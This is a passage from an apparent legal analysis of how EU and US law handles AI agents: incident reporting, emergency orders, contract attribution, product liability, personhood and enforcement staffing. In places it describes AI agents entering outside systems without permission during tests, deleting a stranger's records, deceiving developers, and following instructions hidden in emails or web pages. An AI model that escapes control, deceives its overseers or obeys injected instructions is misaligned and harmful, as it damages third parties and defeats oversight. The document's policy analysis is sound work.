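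This last option is the closest the bill comes to describing an agent, but it could exclude attacks that a human supervisor fails to notice. If an agent attacked a hospital network overnight while an employee of the developer checked its logs once an hour and noticed nothing, the developer might argue that there was meaningful oversight and that the attack therefore falls outside this part of the definition. The part on evading control would cover some such cases, but an agent that followed a careless instruction exactly has not obviously evaded anyone's control. A better definition would depend on whether a person directed the harmful act, because a supervisor who doesn't notice an attack can't protect the victim.

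The bill's incident reporting rules are broader than California's. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident even if it causes no injury or damage, and so does any unauthorised access to a model's weights. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it occurred, and must state whether it involved internal use. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert law enforcement within 24 hours. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a report ten days late could cost up to $10 million.

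However, the bill does not define loss of control. Google could say that it never lost control of Gemini because the model stopped by itself, and Anthropic could say that its models followed the test's instructions. If these arguments succeeded, the broadest reporting duty in the bill would not cover most of the incidents that laboratories disclosed in 2026. The Code's definition would allow the same arguments, because it depends on whether people can still direct, modify or shut down the model. Requiring a report whenever a model enters an outside system without permission would be simpler.

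### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would apply even to an agent that has never been released. The Secretary would have to proceed in two steps.

1. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination. The developer must first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The order lapses after 45 days at the latest.
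2. A final order needs a written finding, and the Secretary can issue it only while the provisional order is still in force. It lasts 90 days and can be renewed, for up to 90 days at a time, only on a new finding based on the facts at that point.

A developer has ten days to request a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. If the developer requests a hearing on day 10, the decision may come as late as day 40, which leaves five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. If the request comes on day 1, the decision is due by day 31, and the provisional order lapses seven days after the decision. Without a renewal, the provisional and final orders together could stop work on a model for at most 135 days.

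Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations could bring up to ten years in prison. Unless the order said otherwise, it would also cover versions of the model that the developer had modified and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. Without this rule, a developer could avoid the order by retraining the model slightly and giving it a new name.

Courts could not normally review a provisional order until a final one had been issued, except on constitutional grounds. This gives one official considerable power, and 45 days is a long time for a company whose competitors keep training. But an agent could easily do serious damage before a court case ended. The high threshold for catastrophic risk is probably the developer's best protection.

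### A stranger's server

Suppose the American laboratory behind the Belgian firm's office agent is testing its next model, which it trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. The laboratory is large enough to fall under every tier of the FRONTIER Act, already sells other models in the EU, and has signed the Code. During a test, an agent based on the new model enters the server of an unrelated wholesaler in Antwerp and deletes the wholesaler's order records, causing $200,000 in damage. Nobody is hurt, and an employee shuts the agent down the next morning.

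| Regime | Must the laboratory report the incident? | Thresholds it misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act and Code of Practice | Within five days on the Commission's view; not at all if Article 2 excludes testing | No fixed amount; the breach must be "serious" |
| California SB-53 | Probably not | Death or bodily injury; catastrophic harm |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Probably not | Much the same as California's |
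| FRONTIER Act, if passed | Within 72 hours, if this is loss of control | None for the report; imminent catastrophic risk for an emergency order |

In Europe, the amount of damage matters less than the dispute over Article 2. If the Commission is right, the laboratory should have assessed the risk of such an escape and must now report the breach. The AI Office could ask it to withdraw a model from the European market, but this model was never on that market. If Scannell is right, the AI Act imposes no duties on the laboratory for this test, although other law, such as the rules on computer crime, remains in force.

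In California, the laboratory must already have, and must follow, a framework that covers internal use. The incident falls far short of the reporting thresholds, since it involved $200,000 and the monetary threshold is $1 billion. The laboratory would have to report it only if the agent had also deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The laboratory might mention the escape in its next quarterly summary, but the law only requires it to summarize risk assessments. The outcome in Illinois would depend on how SB-315 defines an incident.

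The FRONTIER Act would probably lead to a report, since the agent entered a system it was not authorized to enter and continued until morning. The Secretary could not issue an emergency order based on the $200,000 in harm alone. But the definition covers risk as well as past harm, so the Secretary could issue an order if the report showed that the agent was about to do the same to thousands of companies. At $200,000 per company, the harm would exceed $1 billion only if the agent broke into more than 5,000 of them, and a court might still have to decide whether that many break-ins were a "single incident".

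If the laboratory had trained a smaller model, using 5 × 10^25 operations, the model would be at five times the EU's threshold but half the American one. A developer with no larger model would then not have to file a report under any of the American laws or the bill. If the escaping agent belonged to the integrator, even the Commission's argument about pre-training would not apply, because the integrator trains no models of its own. The integrator would be testing a system before sale, which Article 2(8) exempts.

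None of these regimes expressly requires the laboratory to tell the wholesaler. Reports go to the AI Office, a state agency or the Department of Commerce. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all say that they notified the organisations affected or tried to, but two of the three organisations affected by Anthropic's agents had not noticed the intrusion and might otherwise never have known. The wholesaler's duties are clearer than the laboratory's. If the server held customers' personal data, the wholesaler would normally have to report the breach under the GDPR, even if it did not know who was responsible.

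## Contracts made by agents and liability for the harm they cause

A laboratory's agent deleted the Antwerp wholesaler's order records, and the wholesaler would want compensation as well as a report. Its claim raises the question of who pays when software damages something that belongs to somebody else. If the office agent buys the wrong goods, the question is whether the Belgian firm must honour the contract. A firm may have to pay for goods that its agent ordered by mistake even if everyone was careful, while a firm whose agent damages a stranger's server may owe nothing unless somebody was careless.

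### Why software is not an agent in law

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, under the principal's control. A purchasing manager is her employer's agent. She can commit the firm to contracts within her authority and owes it loyalty and care. If she takes a bribe from a supplier, the firm can sue her. Software can't agree to a role, owe a duty or pay damages. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, therefore treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it.

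A company that supplies software can still be an agent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a job applicant could pursue discrimination claims against Workday, whose software screens applicants, on the theory that the company, not its program, was an agent to which employers had delegated part of their hiring. In its decision on Perplexity's browser, the Ninth Circuit likewise looked for a person behind the software. Techdirt remarks that the hard part is working out which person.

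### Electronic agents in American law

Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999. It defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that a person uses to start an action or respond to messages without human review. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents did or saw the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person who voluntarily does something, such as clicking a button, that they have reason to know will complete the deal. The toner negotiation would therefore produce a valid contract in Chicago.

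Section 14 does not determine who is bound by the contract. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the official comments extend this to the output of a person's electronic agent. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 adds that courts may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped form it, if the agent's action is legally attributable to the party to be bound. Canadian provinces have similar statutes. Mexico's Commerce Code attributes a message to the sender if it came from a system that the sender programmed to run automatically.

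UETA's rules on errors are narrower. If the parties agreed on a procedure for catching errors, such as a confirmation code for orders above 100 units, and only one of them skipped it, the other can avoid the effect of an error that the procedure would have caught. A person who makes a mistake when dealing with someone else's electronic agent can also avoid its effect if the software offered no chance to correct it and the person reacts promptly. Ordinary contract law governs all other errors, including those by the buyer's own software.

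### The European rules

The EU has harmonised much less of this. Hacker and Holweg (2026) explain in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* that the E-Commerce Directive requires member states to allow electronic contracts but contains no general rule for attributing the acts of autonomous systems. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* notes that the directive also requires sellers to explain the ordering steps clearly to consumers before they order. Sellers must also provide a way to correct input errors, unless both parties are businesses and agree otherwise.

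National law fills the gap, usually by treating the software's message as the operator's own declaration. The rules on mistakes differ between countries. In 2005 Germany's Federal Court of Justice let a seller cancel the sale of a laptop because faulty software had changed the price the seller had chosen from €2,650 to €245. That reasoning fits an agent that drops a decimal point, but it fits less well when an agent decides to buy in bulk. That looks more like an employee's bad judgement, which German law generally does not accept as a reason to cancel a contract.

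### A thousand chairs

Suppose the manager asks the office agent for 10 chairs at €60 each, and it orders 1,000, so the bill is €60,000 instead of €600. In one version, the agent misreads her message. In another, the seller's page describes the quantity field as a number of chairs, but the field is actually for pallets of 100, so the agent enters "10" and buys 1,000.

If the agent misread the message, the firm has a weak case. In Chicago, UETA's protection for human slips would not apply, because the manager asked for the right number. Under the general law of mistake, the firm would usually have to show that the seller had reason to know of the error, or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. A court could decide that the firm accepted the risk by giving the agent a card without a spending cap. Belgian law broadly requires an excusable mistake about something that the other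 side knew, or should have known, was decisive. In either place, the firm's best argument is that an order of 25 chairs for each of its 40 employees should have looked wrong to the seller.

That argument assumes that a person at the seller saw the order. If the shop's software accepted it, a court would have to decide what the seller "should have known" when nobody there had seen it. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a dispute over trades between computer programs, Singapore's Court of Appeal examined the programmer's state of mind. This works for a program that follows fixed rules, but the people who built the office agent never considered chair orders. A rule in the 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, from the UN's trade law commission UNCITRAL, seems more workable. Under that rule, the seller could not rely on the order if the firm could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew,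 or should have known, this.

If the firm in Chicago lost the argument, it might not have to pay the full price. If it cancelled 990 chairs before delivery and the seller resold them for $57 each instead of $60, the seller's basic loss would be $2,970. A seller with enough stock to serve both buyers could instead claim its lost profit, which at $15 a chair would be $14,850.

Because the page was misleading, the firm could probably cancel in both countries, or argue that the parties had agreed on the 10 chairs that the page described. The seller might reply that a page can't mislead software, but a court can ask whether an ordinary buyer would have read it the same way. If the seller had hidden an instruction that only software could read, no ordinary buyer would have seen it, and the firm would instead have a good case for fraud. The firm would need a record of the page as the agent received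 it.

| Buyer | The agent misreads the request | The seller's page misleads the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Firm in Chicago | Probably must honour the order, unless the seller had reason to know of the error | Can probably cancel or insist on 10 chairs |
| Firm in Belgium | Much the same, if the mistake was inexcusable or the seller could not have noticed it | Can probably cancel |
| Private consumer in Belgium | Can normally withdraw within 14 days | Can withdraw, and has further remedies for misleading practices |

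### Limits that the seller can see

A spending cap that exists only in the firm's private instructions may not affect the contract, because the law often protects a seller who relies on the authority that a buyer's representative appears to have. Hacker and Holweg want to keep this principle for software. The operator would be responsible for what its agent agrees to, unless the other side acts in bad faith or the agent has evidently exceeded its authority.

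Hacker and Holweg's "traffic light" would make it easier to recognise when an agent exceeds its authority. The firm would choose a standard grade of authority, and the agent would present it as a colour for people and as a verifiable certificate for other software. An order for €60,000 under a certificate limited to €1,000 would then not bind the firm. The delegated credentials that NIST is exploring would thus have a definite effect in contract law. Hacker and Holweg also propose a list of transactions that no agent could conclude alone, perhaps including commitments above €1 million. That threshold is far too high for a firm with 40 employees, since a €60,000 mistake could already cost it as much as an employee's annual salary.

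### Consumer law and the Digital Fairness Act

A private buyer of the chairs would have more protection. EU law normally gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from an online purchase without giving a reason, though they may have to pay to return the goods. A seller's agent can also interfere with this right. Bird & Bird's *Retail & Consumer* gives the example of a customer service agent that wrongly tells a buyer that the 14 days are over.

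The rules on consent are harder to apply. Under the Consumer Rights Directive, an order binds a consumer only if they explicitly acknowledge the obligation to pay, typically by clicking a labelled button. Busch (2026), in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, finds it unclear whether an agent can give this acknowledgement. Some agents order through a direct software connection, with no button to click. A strict court could therefore let consumers out of every such purchase, which would give merchants a good reason to refuse agents altogether.

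Busch suggests translating these duties into the protocols that agents use, for instance by adding a withdrawal function for software alongside the withdrawal button for people. CERRE, which published the paper, calls this "compliance by protocol" and expects it to make the rules largely self-enforcing. That expectation seems right for a button or a deadline but less plausible for manipulation. Agents may be immune to countdown timers and emotional advertising, but they can be manipulated with altered images and injected instructions, and Busch doubts that rules written around human weaknesses will cover these.

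The European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* on 11 November 2026 to address part of the problem. It would turn the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive into a regulation that applies directly in all member states. Two of its articles concern software that concludes contracts for consumers. According to Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, the definition of such software does not depend on the AI Act, so it may also cover simple shopping tools that follow fixed rules.

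On first use, a consumer would have to choose one of three settings: confirm every contract, confirm only those that meet criteria such as a price above a set limit, or confirm none. Either of the first two would probably have stopped the purchase of the 1,000 chairs. The sharpest clause, according to Barry Scannell and Laura Casey in Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), applies whatever setting the consumer chose. If the agent's provider earns anything for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation. An agent funded by subscriptions could therefore buy without asking if the consumer had chosen to confirm none, but one funded by commissions would still have to ask each time.

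The clause imposes something like a human agent's duty of loyalty on the company behind the software. Its weakness is the confirmation, because shoppers may click through a notice about commissions as readily as users of coding agents approve requests. It is also unclear how the clause should work for a retailer's own assistant, whose purpose is to sell that retailer's goods.

A breach would automatically count as an unfair practice, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in certain cross-border cases, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text, which would apply 12 months after it enters into force. The rules would not help the Belgian firm, because it is not a consumer. In the United States, Senator Mark Warner has published a draft bill, the AI AGENT Act, that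 would create a registry of trusted agents and require agents to act in their users' interests, as fiduciaries do (CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*).

None of this fully settles who bears the loss when an agent ignores its settings. Busch finds that existing EU consumer law gives little guidance on how to divide that risk among consumer, agent provider and trader. Payment law may help the consumer after a hijacking, since banks must normally refund payments that the customer did not authorise. But a bank could argue that the customer authorised the agent.

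### The revised Product Liability Directive

For harm outside a contract, the main EU instrument is the revised Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853). It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so an agent sold before that date still falls under the 1985 rules. Liability is strict, so the victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not negligence.

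The directive expressly makes software a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. The integrator would count as the manufacturer of the office agent, and the laboratory could also be liable for a defective component. The Belgian firm would not be liable under the directive unless it substantially modified the agent.

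A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's ability to keep learning after sale, its foreseeable interaction with other products, and cybersecurity requirements. An agent that deletes files because of an instruction hidden in an email could well be defective, since this kind of attack is widely known. The attacker's part in the damage would not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim.

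Proving the defect would be the hard part, because the evidence sits on the companies' servers. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence, such as logs and test results, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if

- the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered,
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or
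- the damage came from an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use.

A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. Defendants can rebut all these presumptions. The rule on complexity may matter most for agents, because even developers often can't explain why a model took a particular step.

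The list of recoverable losses is much narrower. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes do not count. Financial loss counts only if it results from one of these kinds of damage.

| What the agent does | Covered by the directive? | Other possible claim |
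|---|---|---|
| Deletes family photos from an employee's own phone | Yes, if a defect caused it | Negligence |
| Deletes a company's order records | No | Negligence; computer crime law |
| Ranks an applicant eleventh because of a career gap | No | Discrimination law; GDPR |
| Orders 1,000 chairs | No | The firm's contract with the integrator |

Most of the mistakes an office agent is likely to make therefore fall outside the directive. The directive is better suited to agents that run household equipment or give medical advice.

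Manufacturers have several defences. They can escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist at the time of sale, unless it came from software, updates or missing security updates under their control. An integrator that still updates its agent would therefore struggle to avoid liability by arguing that the agent's behaviour drifted after the sale. A manufacturer can also argue that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. It would be available for a new kind of failure but hardly for a known one such as prompt injection.

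A laboratory whose agent escapes during a test can more simply argue that it never put the product on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. Gori asks whether good intentions are enough, or whether authorities should examine what the provider did to prevent the escape. The directive gives companies no claim, so the Antwerp wholesaler could not sue under it if it is a company.

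### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

In September 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for victims, including companies, who must prove fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. In certain cases, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault caused the AI system's output or its failure to produce one. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement.

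Claimants lose most from the proposal's withdrawal when they sue businesses that use agents. Suppose the firm ignores the integrator's instruction to check rejected applications, and the office agent rejects a qualified applicant for a discriminatory reason. From December 2027, ignoring that instruction will also breach the AI Act. Under the withdrawn proposal, the court could have presumed that the missing check caused the unfair result, if that was reasonably likely. The applicant must now rely on national rules of proof, though discrimination law already eases her burden of proof in some cases and the GDPR offers compensation for unlawful data processing.

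However, the proposal would not have created a new duty of care or a right to recover purely financial losses where national law gave none. Hacker and Holweg consider the existing combination of the AI Act, cybersecurity law and civil liability workable for now. That view is easier to accept for injury claims than for claims by applicants who have to prove how a ranking was produced.

### Negligence, defects and AB 316

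American victims mostly rely on state tort law. In a negligence claim, they must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and that the defendant's failure to take reasonable care caused their damage. Giving an agent access to a payment card or a server without limits or monitoring could well count as careless. But many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, so a bad purchase or a missed sale will usually fall under contract law.

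Product liability is stricter in principle, but courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida let product claims proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies to the extent that they concerned the design of its app rather than the ideas it expressed. For design defects, American courts often ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm, which makes these claims similar to negligence claims. A victim of the office agent might argue that a compulsory pause before payments was such an alternative.

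California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule applies to the laboratory, the integrator and the firm using the system. Plaintiffs must still prove liability, and defendants can contest causation, blame one another, or argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Courts will have to decide how far defendants can use foreseeability to make much the same argument that the statute bars.

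Two bills in Congress take different approaches to developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue developers. A deployer could be liable as a developer if it substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of June 2025 would instead protect developers from certain claims when professionals use their systems, provided the developers disclose how the systems work. Both bills lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them by then.

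### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its software concerns an Air Canada chatbot. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother died in November 2022, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and then applied for the reduction. Air Canada refused because its actual policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow applications after travel.

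Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument in February 2024. It treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate, and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees.

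The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts. It also rests on negligence, so it does not establish that a company must honour every promise its software makes. Hacker and Holweg contrast the case with that of a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot, which users manipulated into agreeing to an absurd offer. A customer who tricks the software knows the dealer did not intend the offer, whereas Moffatt had no reason to doubt the airline.

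In Germany, the Regional Court of Munich reached a similar result when it issued a temporary injunction against Google, whose AI search summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams. According to Techdirt, the court treated the summaries as Google's own content and held the company directly responsible. Neither case involved an agent that took actions, but courts have at least as much reason to attribute an email's content to a firm when an agent sends it in the firm's name.

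### Strict liability for operators

Moffatt still had to show carelessness. In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, for operators of high-risk AI systems. Operators would have to carry insurance, and their liability would be capped at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and certain financial losses. Operators would include both the business that uses a system and the one that controls its technology in the background, such as an integrator that hosts an agent.

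One argument for holding businesses liable for harm their AI agents cause, even when the business itself was not careless, comes from employment law. If a human assistant carelessly wipes a supplier's database while working, the employer generally pays, however well it supervised the assistant. If an AI agent does the same, the supplier may have to show that someone at the business, the integrator or the AI developer was careless. A business could therefore reduce its liability by replacing staff with software, which seems hard to justify.

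Strict liability also affects how much a business uses an agent. Suppose that each task saves the firm €2 but causes an average of €3 in damage to strangers, even with every reasonable precaution. Under negligence, a firm that takes those precautions pays nothing and keeps using the agent, at a net cost to society of €1 per task. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for the damage, so it would stop. If each task saved €5, it would continue and compensate the victims.

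Opponents answer that the operator is often the party that knows least about the agent. A firm with 40 employees can't inspect the model and might have to pay for a fault that the laboratory introduced overnight. It could try to recover the money, but its contract may limit the integrator's liability to a few months' fees. Courts have also traditionally reserved strict liability for unusual dangers such as explosives, not routine tasks such as ordering toner. If insurers can't estimate how often agents fail, high premiums may keep small firms from using agents even where they are safer than people.

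These objections are persuasive against strict liability for every agent, but they do not undermine the comparison with employees. A narrower rule would make the operator pay for harm whenever the agent's conduct would have been careless in a human employee. The operator would then be liable for the wiped database but not for a reasonable purchase that turned out badly. Full strict liability could be limited to agents that control dangerous equipment or can disrupt many outside systems. Operators of those agents would have a right to recover damages from the integrator or laboratory, and contracts could not remove that right.

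### Agents as legal persons

A more radical proposal would make the agent itself liable. Companies are already non-human legal persons that can own property, sign contracts and be sued. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. Supporters argue that an agent with its own registered assets would give victims one obvious party to sue, so they would not have to work out whether the laboratory, the integrator or the user was at fault. They also argue that contract law would become simpler, because the AI system could be an agent in the legal sense, with its own authority and duties.

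More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics opposed the European Parliament's idea of legal personhood for robots in an open letter in 2018. Idaho and Utah have since passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. One practical difficulty is defining which entity would be the legal person. A developer can copy an agent a thousand times, replace its model or erase its memory, and it is unclear which of the resulting agents would owe the original's debts. A court order also would not deter software as it might deter a company director.

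The more serious objection is that personhood could protect the people who profit from the agent. If the firm gave its agent €1,000 in capital and the agent then caused €200,000 in damage, the victim would recover half a cent for every euro lost. Legislatures could prevent this by requiring the agent to carry insurance, but they could impose the same requirement on the firm without making the agent a person.

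## Who enforces the rules, and with what powers and staff

A job applicant will rarely sue over a ranking, and the AI Act gives her no right to do so. She can use other laws, such as the GDPR, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that public authorities are responsible for almost all enforcement of the Act itself. She therefore has to find the right authority, and that authority needs enough staff to take up her case.

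### Brussels and the national authorities

The AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose AI models. National market surveillance authorities, which also check the safety of ordinary products, supervise most AI systems. The European Data Protection Supervisor supervises systems that the EU's own institutions use.

The Digital Omnibus moved part of this work to the AI Office in Brussels. Under the amended Article 75 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office alone supervises the provider of a system if the same company, or another company in its group, developed the underlying model. It also supervises AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, such as LinkedIn or Google Search. National authorities still supervise some fields, including AI in regulated products and in the administration of justice. They also supervise deployers, unless the deployer is the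 provider or belongs to its group.

This arrangement suits a laboratory that sells its own agents, because one authority can examine both the model and the product. But it makes the choice of supervisor depend on who owns the company. If the American laboratory bought the integrator, the AI Office would take over supervision of the office agent's provider from a national authority, even if the software did not change.

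### Where a complaint about the office agent would go

Suppose the applicant whom the agent ranked eleventh receives a rejection email with no AI label. Because the integrator and the laboratory are separate companies, her complaint about the label should go to a national market surveillance authority. The AI Office also has a complaints tool, but it covers only systems that the Office supervises. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, explains that any person or company can use the tool, even without a professional link to the provider. If she used it by mistake, the Office could forward her complaint with her consent.

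| Complaint | Authority |
|---|---|
| The independent integrator's agent sends unlabelled emails | National market surveillance authority |
| The laboratory sells the agent itself, and its emails have no label | AI Office |
| The firm ignores the instructions on human oversight (from December 2027) | Belgian market surveillance authority, whoever built the agent |
| The firm rejects applicants by solely automated decision | Belgian data protection authority |
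| The laboratory withholds model documentation from the integrator | AI Office |

These responsibilities overlap. If the laboratory sold the agent itself, a single bad shortlist could lead the AI Office to investigate the agent's design, the Belgian market surveillance authority to investigate how the firm used it, and the data protection authority to examine the decision under the GDPR. All three would probably ask for the same logs.

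Another overlap affects the agent as the integrator now sells it. Article 75(2) covers general-purpose systems that deployers can use directly for at least one high-risk purpose. An agent that shortlists applicants and also buys toner fits this description well. If a national authority has sufficient reason to think that such a system breaks the rules, it must work with the AI Office to evaluate it.

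When a national authority wants action against a system that only the AI Office supervises, it can send the Office a reasoned request. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act. By then the provider may have replaced the agent's model, and investigators would have to reconstruct how the old version behaved.

The integrator can also complain about the laboratory, through a channel for companies that build on other companies' models. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the integrator has to give its name, and the laboratory can get access to the file to defend itself. A small company that depends on one laboratory's model would hesitate to use this channel. People who work with a provider have a safer option, because the whistleblower tool accepts anonymous reports.

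### The powers that began on 2 August 2026

The duties of GPAI providers began a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to

- demand documents and information,
- evaluate a model and require access to it,
- order a provider to correct a breach or reduce a risk,
- restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and
- impose fines.

For a large laboratory, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes.

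*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how evaluations work. The European Commission can request access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, even if this exceeds the access that the provider's own employees have. It can also require the provider to turn off logging of the evaluators' activity. This is useful for testing agents, because a developer that saw the test scenarios could train its next model to pass them.

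In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. There must be a risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act. Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

The AI Office has further powers over the systems it supervises. Under Article 75a of the EU AI Act, its inspectors can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. The Office can also charge a company that broke the rules for the full cost of the investigation. For an American laboratory with only a sales office in Dublin, an order to provide access to its AI system will probably matter more than an inspection.

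So far the Office has relied on the mildest of these powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Its inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic had not become formal investigations by early December. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has said that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

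### Staff and pay

The unit that evaluates the most capable models had 36 people when the new powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A Commission official told Tech Policy Press that the AI safety team had 38 people, the regulation and compliance team had 34, and the whole Office had 145. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice had recommended 100 people for the safety unit and 200 for implementing the Act as a whole, compared with 72 in the two teams combined.

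The Commission says it has what it needs to enforce the Act. Its legal powers are largely sufficient, but its own proposal for 38 more posts, which depends on the EU's 2027 budget, suggests that it needs more staff. Even if all 38 people joined the safety team, the team would have 76. In a recital to the Digital Omnibus, the European Union calls for adequate staff, money and technical resources for the Office, but leaves the amounts to the budget procedure.

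Pay makes the posts harder to fill. Gardhouse and colleagues compared base salaries for technical specialists, converted into US dollars.

| Employer | Base salary |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000–175,000 |
| METR, a non-profit evaluator | $200,000–340,000 |
| Leading AI companies' European offices | $241,000–422,000, with some above $724,000 |

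The comparison somewhat exaggerates the Office's disadvantage, because EU officials pay no national income tax on their salaries and many receive allowances, but the best-paid specialist at the Office still earns less than the lowest salary at its British counterpart. Gardhouse and colleagues add that slow recruitment has left posts vacant, and that it is unclear where the Office will get the computing power to test large models. The British institute has priority access to national supercomputers.

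Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for active enforcement, told Tech Policy Press that the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. This is sensible for systemic risk, but it would leave little time for the everyday agents that the same providers sell, which the Digital Omnibus put under the Office's exclusive supervision.

National authorities matter more for agents built by independent integrators, and some have barely started. Only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their single point of contact by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). A German draft law from September 2025 planned 100 posts for the country's authority. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*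 (2026) acknowledges that enforcement will depend partly on whether member states designate these authorities and give them enough resources.

### Standards, self-assessment and occasional monitoring

A small staff would matter less if companies had clear rules and applied them correctly. The AI Act largely relies on this. Technical standards spell out its general requirements in detail, and providers mostly assess their own compliance.

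A joint committee of two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is writing the standards, which are late. Most of the committee's members come from industry. Gardhouse and colleagues report that academics and civil society groups may join but often lack the money or do not know they can. The researchers expected the standards for high-risk systems in the last quarter of 2026. The delay was a key reason for postponing the high-risk duties. If the process fails, the Commission can write binding "common specifications" instead.

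Finished standards would still leave providers much choice. The planned guidance on accuracy sets out metrics and methods, but no minimum score. The integrator could therefore measure the accuracy of its applicant ranking correctly and still set its own minimum. The Code of Practice also lets model providers choose the measures they consider "appropriate" and justify their choice. It mentions ways to identify agents and monitor incidents, but requires neither.

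Providers also classify their own systems, which can be difficult. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 AI uses. The study dates from March 2023, before lawmakers had agreed the final text and long before the Commission's draft guidelines, so experts could probably classify more of them now. But some cases remain unclear. For example, an agent that trains a company's employees may or may not count as part of a vocational training institution.

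Self-assessment is normal in European product law, and no authority could test every agent before sale. General wording also stays applicable longer than a list of prescribed tests. These are good reasons to let companies make the first judgement, provided somebody checks it later.

Gardhouse and colleagues find the later checks too infrequent for agents. Most reporting happens before a product reaches the market, and periodic updates can satisfy many of the remaining duties. If the integrator registered its recruitment agent in the EU database, and three months later the agent had learned from managers to mark down career gaps, the registration would still accurately describe the agent as sold, but the authority could not learn of the change from it. The provider must monitor the agent after sale and report serious incidents, but a gradual change in rankings may never look like an incident.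 Gardhouse and colleagues want regulators to be able to see continuously how agents behave in use.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which The Future Society and two other groups argue that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to be able to verify claims about matters such as computing power and test results.

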